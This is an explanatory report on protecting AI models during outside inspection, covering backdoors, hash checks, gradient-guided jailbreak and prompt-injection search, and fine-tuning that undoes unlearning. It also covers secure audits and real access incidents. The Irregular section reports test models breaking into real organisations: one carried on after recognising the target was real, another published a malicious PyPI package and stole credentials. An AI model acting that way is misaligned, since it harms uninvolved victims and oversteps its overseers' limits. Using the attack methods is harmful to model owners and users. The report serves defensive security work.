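*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that hides how a program works. Bogdanov and colleagues consider such constructions far from practical. However, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove backdoors without detecting them. Their method for removing all backdoors at once requires the correct answers to follow a particular kind of mathematical pattern, which there is little reason to expect of a general-purpose language model.

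None of these theorems helps an attacker who alters a model when the owner still has a clean copy. They concern how hard it is to find a backdoor by studying or querying a model, whereas the owner only has to compare two files. A single different bit proves that the file is not the original, and the owner can then restore the clean copy without learning what the change did. By contrast, Khilar's test for reading triggers out of weights found nothing once the attacker had trained the model to evade it.

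### Hashes, read-only copies and signatures

Comparing cryptographic hashes is a convenient way to check whether a tool has changed a model file. SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. At one gigabyte per second, hashing a 140 GB model takes less than two and a half minutes.

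The owner should compute the model's hashes before the tool gets any access, and store them where the tool can't change them. If the tool only needs to read the model, the owner can then give it a read-only copy. The write protection has to come from outside the tool's account, because a tool that can change its own permissions can turn it off. If the tool needs to fine-tune or steer the model, the owner can make a copy on a separate machine and delete it after the test. A thief could take this copy too, so it needs the same protection against theft as the original.

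After the scan, the owner hashes the files again, preferably on a different machine, since malware on the machine that ran the scan could report the old hashes. If the hash of a read-only copy has changed, the tool's report is also suspect, because the tool may have examined an altered model.

An owner that releases its model can sign the list of hashes with a private key so that users can check that their files match. A signature would have exposed PoisonGPT to anyone who checked the files against EleutherAI's real public key, but not to someone who also took the key from the lookalike page. Signatures also fail if an attacker gets into the release system, as LiteLLM's validly signed malicious version showed.

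Kurita and colleagues recommended checking hashes back in 2020, but warned that users still have to trust whoever first published the weights. A matching hash proves that a file hasn't changed since the owner recorded the hash. It doesn't prove that the file was safe at the time, or that the server uses only that file:

| What happened | Does the hash of the weight file change? | A better check |
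|---|---|---|
| A tool overwrote some weights | yes | none needed |
| The model had a backdoor before the first hash | no | tests of behaviour, which may miss it |
| A tool changed the running copy in memory | no | restart from a file with a verified hash |
| Someone added an adapter or changed the system prompt | no | hashes of everything the server loads |
| Someone altered the software that serves the model | no | hashes of the software, checked from another machine |
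| A tool planted a backdoor during compression | yes, but honest compression changes it too | repeat the compression with trusted software |

Hurel and colleagues list tampering with the serving software among the risks of giving outsiders access to a company's servers. For a hosted model, such tampering may be easier than editing the weights, because a few lines of code can change the answers to selected prompts.

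### How likely is poisoning by a detection tool?

There seems to be no publicly documented case of a detection tool poisoning a model's weights. Hurel and colleagues' example of model manipulation is WormGPT, a criminal chatbot whose creator fine-tuned an open model without tampering with anyone else's copy. They rate write access as the most dangerous kind of access, but their table of security controls has no entry for model manipulation. The nearest measure is sandboxed fine-tuning, which they list under jailbreaks.

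Chen and colleagues cite two allegations of sabotage by people who already had access. A 2019 lawsuit accused Tencent Cloud of deliberately making a startup's model perform worse, and in 2024 an intern at ByteDance allegedly planted malicious code in the company's AI training system. Neither case involved a detection tool, but both suggest that a trusted service or employee is a more realistic threat than a mathematically hidden backdoor.

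Recent attackers have mostly used ordinary malware. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and showed more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. The attackers used a lookalike name, as Mithril Security had done, but they added a program that stole data from Windows computers. The compromised versions of Trivy and LiteLLM also targeted credentials. Attackers can use stolen passwords immediately, but a backdoor is useful only if the owner deploys the altered model and the attacker can then get the trigger into its input.

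The lack of known cases is only modest evidence of safety, because a backdoor that works as intended may go unnoticed for years. Poisoning still looks unlikely when a tool reads a copy that the owner deletes afterwards, since the tool's changes can't reach customers. The risk is higher when a tool returns a converted or compressed model for the owner to deploy, because the owner can't use a hash comparison to tell malicious changes from legitimate ones.

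## Does inspecting a model make it easier to attack?

Someone who can't change a model can still attack it through its input. An adversarial attack is an input crafted to make a model give an output its owner tried to prevent. Jailbreaks are one kind. Another is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads on someone else's behalf. A detection tool could help an attacker with both, because its readings can guide the search for such inputs and its report may list inputs that work.

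### What gradients add to the search

Suppose an attacker wants a model to write a sentence that it would normally refuse to write. The loss L = −Σ log p(tᵢ) measures how unlikely the model is to write the sentence, where p(tᵢ) is the probability it gives to the sentence's i-th token after the prompt and the tokens before it. L is zero if the model is certain to write the sentence. The attacker looks for extra prompt text that lowers L.

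There are more possible 20-token strings than particles in the known universe, as Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about a million ways to change just one token in such a string. An attacker who sees only the model's replies has to search by trial and error, and a flat refusal doesn't show whether an attempt came close. An attacker with access to gradients can use one backward pass to get a rough estimate of how each of these changes would affect the loss, then test only the most promising.

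Gradients give only rough estimates of how replacing a word will affect a language model, because they describe the effect of a tiny change and replacing a word is a large one. Images are easier to attack because a pixel can be made very slightly darker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) calls gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable" and says that expert humans routinely do better. One standard method needs about 256,000 trials to produce a single 20-token string. Against one defence, the paper's gradient attack succeeded 96 percent of the time, but an attack that learned only from scores for its attempts reached 98 percent.

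Gradient attacks have improved since then. *Claudini* (2026) used AI agents to redesign the search algorithms. Against an open OpenAI model that screens requests for safety, the best new algorithm succeeded 80 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the best existing one. Against a 70-billion-weight model hardened against prompt injection, the new algorithm succeeded 100 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent, even though the agents had developed it on smaller, unrelated models. Running it still required the target's own gradients. Better algorithms therefore make access to a closed model's gradients more valuable to an attacker.

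### Practising on a similar model

An attacker who can't get the target's gradients can develop an input on a model with public weights and then try it on the target, but the results vary between targets. *TAO-Attack* (2026) reports that text developed on an open model with 7 billion weights succeeded 82 percent of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo but had low success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. Wang and Luan note that a copy of the target made from its answers could be a closer match to practice on.

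An attack developed on one model can be much less effective against a slightly different one. *Snare* (2026) found that attack inputs developed on a base model lost much of their effect on a lightly fine-tuned version of it. A company that fine-tunes an open model and keeps the result private therefore has some protection from attackers who have only the original. It loses that protection if an outside tool exports gradients from the private version.

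### How much white-box access helps

Attacks succeed more often on open models than on closed ones. *TeleAI-Safety* (2025) attributes the difference partly to closed services' content filters, which block some attacks before the model can give a harmful answer. The difference therefore doesn't measure how much white-box access helps an attacker.

A fairer comparison runs both kinds of attack on the same models. Hong, Wu and colleagues did this in *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2025, revised 2026), using 100 harmful requests and five small open models. They tried 16 attacks that need only queries and four that need access to the model's internals. On average, the black-box attacks turned a safe response into a harmful one for 21.2 percent of requests, and the white-box attacks did so for 22.5 percent. The gap was usually wider between the strongest attacks of each kind:

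| Model | Harmful answers without an attack | Strongest black-box attack | Strongest white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 55% | 71% | 81% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 52% | 85% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 90% | 98% |
| Phi-4-instruct | 18% | 80% | 81% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 97% | 78% |

The black-box column shows the best of 16 attacks and the white-box column the best of only four, so access to internals may add more than the table shows. On the other hand, the white-box attacks averaged 59 recorded calls per request, while the groups of black-box attacks averaged between one and four.

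Outsiders can't repeat this comparison on closed models, but black-box attacks alone can often succeed against them. The average attack succeeded only 4.7 percent of the time on GPT-5.2, but the strongest succeeded 42 percent of the time. The strongest attacks reached 36 percent on Gemini 3 Flash and 68 percent on Claude Sonnet 4. A real attacker would use whichever attack works best, and these attacks require only a customer account.

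### Attacks that change the model

The advantage of deeper access is much clearer when the attacker can change the model. Che and colleagues studied such changes as a way to evaluate models. They used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct "unlearn" biology knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, which produced 65 models, counting different stages of training. They then tried to restore the knowledge with five attacks on the input and six that tampered with the activations or weights.

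The original model answered 70 percent of a set of multiple-choice biology questions correctly. After the most successful unlearning method, it scored 26 percent, about the same as guessing. The best input attack raised the score to only 28 percent, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66 percent. An evaluator who had tried only prompts would have wrongly concluded that the model no longer had the knowledge.

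On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack. The UK's AI Security Institute also tried input attacks that it had kept secret from the rest of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat them on 60 models. Che and colleagues therefore suggest using tampering to make a cautious estimate of what an unknown future prompt might draw out of a model. That estimate isn't a guaranteed upper limit. Larger models may also behave differently, since all the models tested came from one original with 8 billion weights.

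Fine-tuning undid the unlearning in every model that was still generally useful, using at most 16 steps and 128 examples. A dishonest tool maker with fine-tuning access can immediately use the knowledge recovered from a fine-tuned copy. Gradient access poses a different risk to the owner, because a prompt found with gradients might also work on the version that customers use, for anyone who learns the prompt.

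### Guidance from a fine-tuning service

An owner can help attackers without releasing any gradients. Companies that let customers fine-tune a closed model usually report the training loss so that customers can tell whether training is going well. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) showed that these values could guide a search for prompt injections against Google's Gemini models.

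The attack started with 40 handwritten injections, which succeeded 27.5 percent of the time against Gemini 1.5 Flash. A search guided by the reported losses raised the success rate to 65.3 percent. A control search that used random numbers instead of the losses reached 43.8 percent, probably because it kept the best of many attempts. The losses account for a little over half of the improvement. The search took up to 60 hours per injection, but the whole set of attacks cost less than $10, and many of the injections also worked on other Gemini models.

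A detection tool's scores could create the same problem. One score from a fixed probe reveals almost nothing about the weights, but someone who can change a prompt and see the new score thousands of times can use those scores to search for a prompt that the probe misses. A yes-or-no verdict gives much less guidance because most small changes to the prompt don't change the verdict.

### Test results as a hazard

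The results of a legitimate test can be more useful to an attacker than the access that produced them, because someone who steals a working bypass doesn't have to find one. Charnock and colleagues warn that the results may also reveal weaknesses in the owner's safety classifiers.

Backdoor scanners produce especially sensitive results. Microsoft says its scanner returns "a ranked list of trigger candidates" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). If the model has a backdoor and is still in use, the list may contain a working trigger that perhaps only the person who planted the backdoor knew before the scan.

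Removing part of the trigger may not make the report safe. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested incomplete triggers on models they had backdoored themselves. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. An 8-billion-weight Llama model often responded to three of the five tokens, though a third model was less sensitive. Because partial triggers can work, an owner also can't rely on a filter that blocks only the exact trigger.

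A published detector can also help an attacker train a model or craft an input that evades it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cautions that a backdoor trained against a known probe may not show the usual signs.

### When it helps to find the fault first

The usual reply is that a weakness exists whether or not anyone inspects the model, so it is better for a defender to find it first. Casper and colleagues add that stronger attacks give developers better examples of failure to train against. OpenAI, writing about its Atlas browser's defences, calls discovering attacks "a necessary prerequisite for building robust mitigations".

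OpenAI's work with government testers supports this. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's engineers at first thought existing safeguards made the flaws useless to an attacker. The testers then combined the flaws with a known way of hijacking AI agents and could take over another user's agent about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025).

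The reply works well here because the owner could fix the fault quickly on its own servers. Faults in the model itself are harder to fix. *No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026) describes a way to spread a model's safety behaviour over more of its neurons. On Qwen2.5-7B, this cut the successes of one gradient-based attack from 238 to 9 out of 313. But another attack, which removes the pattern of activations associated with refusing, still succeeded 289 times. That may be acceptable for a hosted model, whose users can't edit its activations, but anyone can edit them once the weights are public.

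A repair may also fail against an attacker who knows about it. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to have near-zero attack success rates. By adapting their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. An owner should therefore have someone try to break the repair before treating a leaked finding as harmless.

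If the weights are public, the owner can release a corrected version but can't recall copies people have already downloaded. A leaked backdoor trigger would endanger those users for as long as they kept the old version.

The reply also assumes that attackers could have found the fault themselves. This is reasonable for an open model, since anyone can compute its gradients, so a leaked report mostly saves attackers time. It is less convincing for a closed model. Attackers can practise on the best open models, which *TamperBench* (2026) puts only several months behind the closed ones, but attacks developed on one model often fail on another. Gradients from the closed model itself would give attackers information about it that they can't get elsewhere.

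A tool's findings can give attackers new information even if the tool exports no gradients. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute models with their guardrails removed and unreleased prototypes of its safeguards. Such access lets testers study each safeguard separately, while a customer sees only whether a request got through. If the results leaked before OpenAI could act on them, attackers would be better off than if nobody had tested the model. But if a tool computes gradients on the owner's machines and sends out only a verdict, the tool maker may learn less about how to attack the model than an ordinary customer could.

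### Coordinated disclosure

Coordinated disclosure is security researchers' standard way to handle a fault that has not yet been fixed. The finder reports it privately to whoever can fix it, and the two sides agree on when to publish. The delay gives the owner time to protect its users, and the deadline, often 90 days for ordinary software, stops the owner from keeping the fault secret indefinitely. The finder can also withhold details that would mainly help attackers, as Carlini and colleagues did with the widths of two OpenAI models.

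In the Gemini case, the attack method was public for more than two months before Google fixed the problem. Labunets and colleagues told Google about it on 18 November 2024 and published their paper in January 2025. In early April, Google restricted the training settings the attack relied on. A 90-day deadline would have expired in mid-February, also before the fix. The decision was difficult for Google because developers use the same settings and loss values for legitimate fine-tuning.

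Faults in AI models complicate the procedure further. If an input works on several companies' models, the tool maker has to report it to each company and can't safely publish until the last one has fixed its model. If the fault is a backdoor, the person who released the model may have planted it, and a private report to that person would then only warn the attacker. The tool maker should instead report the backdoor to the site that hosts the model and to the companies known to use it. As few people as possible should see the report until those companies have stopped using the model, because the evidence needed to convince them may include a working trigger.

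## What has gone wrong when outsiders were given access?

Researchers have found many ways to leak or attack a model through a tool's readings. In the publicly known cases where a company gave outsiders access and something went wrong, the causes were simpler, including copied files, a guessable web address and an internet connection that nobody had checked.

### Meta's LLaMA weights

In February 2023, Meta sent its language model LLaMA to outside researchers it had approved. Somebody then posted the complete model, including its weights, on BitTorrent, where files are very hard to withdraw because users pass copies directly to each other. Hurel and colleagues cite a letter about the leak that US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley sent to Mark Zuckerberg that June, but don't say who posted the files.

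The leak of Meta's model has been classed as accidental exposure and blamed on human and technical errors and inadequate protections. Meta didn't mean to publish the model, but this label makes the leak sound more complicated than it was. The version with 65 billion weights takes up about 130 GB, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Meta approved which researchers got a copy, and after that apparently only their good faith kept the copies private.

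An owner who sends model files to a tool maker takes the same risk, although a different watermark in each copy could at least show whose copy leaked.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to a dozen launch partners and about 40 other organisations, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, a small group in a private Discord channel was using the model on the day of the announcement. Bloomberg first reported this two weeks later, after the group had shown Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

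One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, which provided part of the access. The group found the model by guessing its web address from the pattern Anthropic used for other models. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that the guess drew on information hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The Mercor leak therefore made it easier to misuse the contractor's access.

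A hidden web address offers little protection, since anyone who knows the naming pattern can guess likely addresses. The most natural reading of the reports is that the contractor's ordinary permissions plus the right address were enough to open Mythos. If so, those permissions covered far more than the contractor's work required. But both articles retell Bloomberg's, and neither specifies which check failed.

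Anthropic said at the time that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that environment. Neither article suggests that the group obtained weights. The group told Bloomberg it was merely curious, and Bloomberg reported that it hadn't used the model for cyberattacks.

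Still, Anthropic was specifically trying to restrict who could use Mythos. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, so a leak was bound to happen. He also concluded that China must already have gained access, but that is speculation.

### The tests run with Irregular

In 2026, several AI models attacked real companies during tests run by Irregular, a startup that measures how well models can hack. In these capture-the-flag exercises, a model is supposed to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Model owners switch off some of the usual safeguards for the tests to measure what the model can do.

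Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account. In July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an internal test and into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. It found six runs in which Claude had reached the internet from Irregular's environment and broken into the systems of three organisations. The prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular.

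Four of the six runs hit the same organisation, whose web domain matched the name of the fictional target. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually identified the target as real in its written reasoning, but carried on.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling the fictional company's staff to install a Python library that didn't exist. It wrote a malicious library with that name and published it on PyPI. The library stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, which checks software rather than AI models and installs new Python libraries to look for malware. When it installed this one, Claude's code stole the scanner's credentials, and Claude used them to get further into the security company's systems.

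In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the target as real.

The other owners' accounts are shorter:

- OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models attacked a real website that shared a name with the fictional target, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, two days after Anthropic had told Irregular about its own cases.
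- Meta said it had learned of its incident from Irregular and would publish a full review once it had all the facts, according to 凤凰网科技's *美AI三巨头翻车牵出这家以色列小公司，它是谁、做错了什么？* (2026), which relays a CNBC report.
- Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, writes that the model guessed passwords in one case and found published credentials in the other two. Google said that the incidents did no damage and that it didn't regard them as misalignment, Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports.

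Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* treats all the disclosures as one issue from a single test scenario. Its engineers had chosen a company name they believed to be fictional and missed a little-known real domain. Irregular says the models had the correct internal addresses and that fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations went wrong, usually after hundreds of steps.

This doesn't fit Anthropic's account, in which each of the three incidents involved a different scenario. A clash of names can't explain the PyPI attack or the scan of 9,000 targets. The incidents have the open internet connection in common. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, also objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared cause doesn't turn several incidents into one. He noticed that Irregular explains the clash of names as an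 oversight, as the result of an obscure domain, and as something that can happen when somebody registers a domain later. Irregular's plan to recheck names continuously would directly solve only the last of these.

The two sides may never have agreed on whether the tests should have internet access. Irregular argues that some tests need it to be realistic, since real attackers use the internet. A source told Sabin that Irregular and the AI companies hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests that were typically connected to the internet. If so, Anthropic's prompt described an environment that Irregular hadn't built. Irregular has since cut off internet access for every model it tests, according to an anonymous source in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

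*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) treats the affair more as a failure to manage a supplier than as four companies losing control of their models. That seems right about the connection, but the models' behaviour made matters worse. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them both to operational security and to two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September the company had searched about 481 million transcripts and found a fourth case, also in a test built by the same partner.

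Irregular says it has no evidence of a breach of any customer's systems or a leak of any customer's data, which is the most important point in its account for model owners. Anthropic says the tests ran on machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems. The victims were outside organisations that had never agreed to take part.

### When the internet was on deliberately

The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar problem at about the same time, though it had connected its tests to the internet on purpose. It told the models which networks they could attack, but not what they could do on the open internet. OpenAI writes that the institute found 19 unsanctioned events, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of those two, the model used an access token that another company's agent had left in public view. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't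 say if there were more* that Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented online personas, put malicious code into a real software project and sent phishing emails to the project's developers. The institute told The Record that it had found no harm.

It noticed the activity three days after the test began, when its monitoring picked up unusual data transfers, and contained it within about an hour. The incidents at Irregular happened as early as April, and nobody noticed them until late July. Irregular says its logs are hard to monitor because a hacking test is full of suspicious activity even when it goes well. If a test is meant to be offline, watching network traffic avoids much of this difficulty, because any outside connection is a fault.

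### Business software, stolen tokens and open folders

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software but didn't reach any model weights. Model inspection wasn't involved, but a detection tool could create a similar opening if its dashboard or reporting system connects to the owner's network.

Hurel and colleagues describe an earlier case that began with stolen credentials. In August 2025, Google reported that thieves had taken access tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce customer records. These tokens let software log in without a password, and they work for whoever holds them. The thieves used them to copy large volumes of customer data. According to Drift's maker, Salesloft, the thieves were mainly looking for more credentials, including keys to Amazon's cloud.

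There is less evidence that outsiders have misused access after a project ended. Hurel and colleagues give the example of a folder that an Anthropic contractor had left open to anyone, which Business Insider reported in July 2025. It contained guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models, and there was no sign that anyone had misused it. But the problem was a badly configured folder, not an account that someone forgot to close. LiteLLM's October compromise is a better example, because it began with a key that had been public since May and that nobody had revoked.

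### Comparing the cases

| Case | Access the outsiders had | What failed | What was exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | the complete model files | nothing prevented further copying | all the weights |
| Drift, 2025 | tokens for customer records | thieves stole the tokens | customer data and credentials |
| Contractor's folder, 2025 | fine-tuning guidance | the folder was open to anyone | the guidance, with no known misuse |
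| Mythos, April 2026 | a contractor's environment | a guessable address and, probably, permissions that were too broad | use of the model |
| Irregular, found July 2026 | models with reduced safeguards | an internet connection that the owners didn't expect | other organisations' data and credentials |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | models with reduced safeguards | unclear rules for using the internet | real accounts and services, with no harm found |
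| Cathedral, October 2026 | third-party business software | a way in through that software | business systems, but no weights |

None of these cases involved rebuilding weights from a tool's output. The only weights that leaked were LLaMA's, and Meta had supplied those files itself. Nearly all the other problems came from accounts, shared environments and weak containment. The distillation campaigns copied models' behaviour through customer accounts, not detection tools. The known recovery of weights from a commercial language model is still Carlini and colleagues' approved experiment on the last layer.

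### How much the public record leaves out

The missing cases could be very different from the known ones. Hurel and colleagues note that there is still no comprehensive framework for reporting such incidents publicly. Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the data company Sapien, says in 凤凰网科技's article that AI companies have no legal duty to disclose test results, although they have reasons to disclose some. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google thought its three incidents didn't require public disclosure. It confirmed them seven weeks after Anthropic's first report. Irregular has never published a total.

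Victims don't always notice a break-in. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations that Claude had broken into, and neither had detected anything. Anthropic itself found the incidents only because another company's disclosure prompted it to look.

Quiet thefts are the most likely to be missing from public reports. LLaMA's leak became known because somebody posted the files publicly, but outsiders would have nothing to report if a thief kept a stolen model private. The lack of known cases of attackers reconstructing weights from activations is therefore weak evidence on its own that such cases are rare. A stronger reason to expect few of them is that attackers have easier options, such as using the model through a contractor's login or copying its files.

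Most of these cases also concern contractors or hacking tests, and their lessons apply to some detection tools more than others. A deception test that lets the model run commands can set off an incident like those at Irregular, but a file scanner or a probe can't, because neither gives the model a way to act.

### What a tool maker can learn from it

A tool maker whose tests let the model run commands shouldn't rely on a prompt or a contract as proof that a machine is offline. It can try to reach an outside address from that machine before every run, and cancel the run if the attempt succeeds. Rare failures matter because testers run many simulations. Irregular runs at least thousands before a release, so even a failure rate just below 1 in 10,000 could produce an incident every few releases.

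The PyPI case shows that the tool itself is also at risk, because a tool that installs or runs whatever a model produces may be running an attack. In the Mythos case, a whole chat group apparently gained access to a restricted model through a single employee of a contractor. A tool maker can limit the damage by giving each employee access only to the model under test, and only while the test lasts.

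Irregular also recommends agreeing in advance on how to share transcripts after an incident. Both sides need them to find out what happened, but Anthropic at first held back most of its transcripts to protect the organisations that Claude had attacked.

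## Can a model be inspected without being handed over?

An owner can keep its model somewhere the tool maker can test it but can't take it away, rather than sending out the files as Meta did with LLaMA. The tool maker might submit analyses through an interface, work in a guarded room on the owner's premises, use an enclave, or rely on cryptography that hides the data during the computation. These options all protect the weights to some degree, and differ more in whom each side has to trust and whether the owner can see the test.

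### Why the test needs protection too

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that protecting only the owner's secrets weakens an audit, because an owner that hosts the model and sees every question can prepare for the next test. The paper compares this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in the cars recognised the official test from steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and let the emission controls underperform at all other times. Volkswagen needed software to detect the test because the cars were in other people's hands. An AI company runs its model on its own servers and usually knows when a test is taking place, so it could swap in a better-behaved version.

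Even an honest owner can spoil a test if logged questions accidentally end up in later training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence that benchmark questions had leaked into the training data of about half of 31 models. Those benchmarks were public, so the study shows that contamination is common but not that owners train on evaluators' private queries. The designers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, still considered the risk serious enough that they tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set away from the company's API.

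Bucknall and colleagues define a mutual privacy problem as one where the model owner and the evaluator each need something the other wants to keep private. In set notation, P_M is what the owner wants to keep private and R_E is what the evaluator needs from the owner, while P_E is what the evaluator wants to keep private and R_M is what the owner needs from the evaluator. The problem exists when P_M ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_M are both non-empty. In a typical case, an evaluator running a deception probe needs activations that the owner wants to hide, and the owner wants to check that nobody is extracting the model by looking at prompts that the evaluator wants to hide.

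The risk of letting a model's owner watch a tool work depends on the tool. A scanner that looks for malicious code in files would be only slightly less effective. Watching could make a copy test useless, because the owner of the suspect model may have done the copying. If that owner learned the 250 fixed questions in a test like TokenPrint, they could train the model to answer them differently.

Keeping an auditor's methods secret from the model owner can also weaken the audit. After an early audit by the evaluation group now called METR, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that evaluators could get much of the same benefit from deeper access and more information about the model. That seems right for most tests, since an owner can explain how its model works without seeing the questions.

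### Approved analyses through an interface

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) uses "de facto white-box" for access that lets an evaluator run any analysis on a model without copying its parameters. Two research projects named in the paper, NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric, offer roughly this kind of access. A researcher writes code that reads or changes activations, and a remote server runs it on the model and returns the requested values. These projects serve open models, though, so a leak of the weights would harm no one.

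The owner of a closed model would want to check each analysis before it runs, and the evaluator would have to write the code without seeing the model. The owner can help by supplying a mock model with the same inputs, outputs and layer names as the real one but meaningless weights. The evaluator gets the code working on the mock model and submits it. The owner then reads the code, runs it on the real model and releases the agreed output.

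A mock model with the right layer sizes reveals the architecture, including the model's width. It can show that a probe's code runs but not whether the probe works, because the probe's coefficients have to be fitted to real activations. The owner therefore also needs to approve a fitting run, though the fitted coefficients can stay with the owner.

When the owner runs an evaluator's code on its model, it relies on its reviewers to spot code that would leak a secret in a harmless-looking report. The evaluator has to trust the owner to run the code on the right model and return the true result. The owner also reads the whole test, and Bucknall and colleagues object to this in a similar interface that Trask and others proposed in 2023.

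### A guarded room at the owner's site

In American patent cases, an expert for one side often reads the other side's source code in a locked room, on a computer with no network connection, and can take away only a limited number of printed pages. A model owner could set up the same kind of room, with a terminal connected to a server that holds the weights and a guard who checks what leaves.

Tlaie and Farrell consider on-site testing the most secure option but "currently unfeasible" as a general system. Governments may see foreign inspectors as spies, and no international body inspects AI as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. These objections apply mainly to compulsory inspections across borders. In the meantime, Tlaie and Farrell recommend voluntary visits, which need little more than a contract when the evaluators are from the same country.

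A room with no outside connection stops an intruder who has stolen an evaluator's password, because the password works only inside the room. It protects the evaluator less, since the test still runs on the owner's hardware and the owner could record every prompt. The evaluator could bring its own computer, load the weights onto it in the room and leave the disks behind for destruction. But that computer could contain a hidden transmitter, and few owners are likely to accept that risk.

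### How an enclave shows what it is running

An enclave depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer puts into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory.

The machine also computes a hash of each layer of software before starting it, from the firmware up to the application. The chip signs an attestation report that lists these hashes. Whoever requests the report sends a fresh random number that the report must include, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.

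A hash means little to someone who doesn't know which software produces it. Developers therefore try to publish the source code and make the build reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the code gets exactly the same file and hash. The lowest layers, such as the processor's firmware, are closed source, and users have to trust the chip maker for those.

The hashes in an attestation report describe the software as it was at startup. If that software lets an administrator log in remotely, the administrator can change it after everyone has checked the report, so an enclave's operating system has to leave such features out. A valid report also can't show that a test is good. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026), attestation shows that the declared model processed the declared input, but not that its output was fair or correct.

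### Attestable Audits, step by step

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that tests a model while hiding the weights from the auditor and the questions from the owner. An audit runs as follows:

1. The enclave starts, creates a pair of encryption keys and puts the public one in an attestation report. Both sides check the chip maker's signature and compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed to use.
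2. The owner uses the public key to set up a secret key that only it and the enclave know, encrypts the weights with it and sends them in. The auditor does the same with the test code and questions, using a different secret key.
3. The enclave decrypts everything and runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area inside the enclave. Malicious code from either side then can't tamper with the software that signs the result.
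4. A single aggregate result comes out, such as the share of correct answers. The enclave signs it together with hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and publishes this record in a public log.

The design also lets a customer use the model after the audit inside another enclave, which won't run any model whose hash doesn't match the audited model's. That would stop an owner from passing the audit with one model and selling another.

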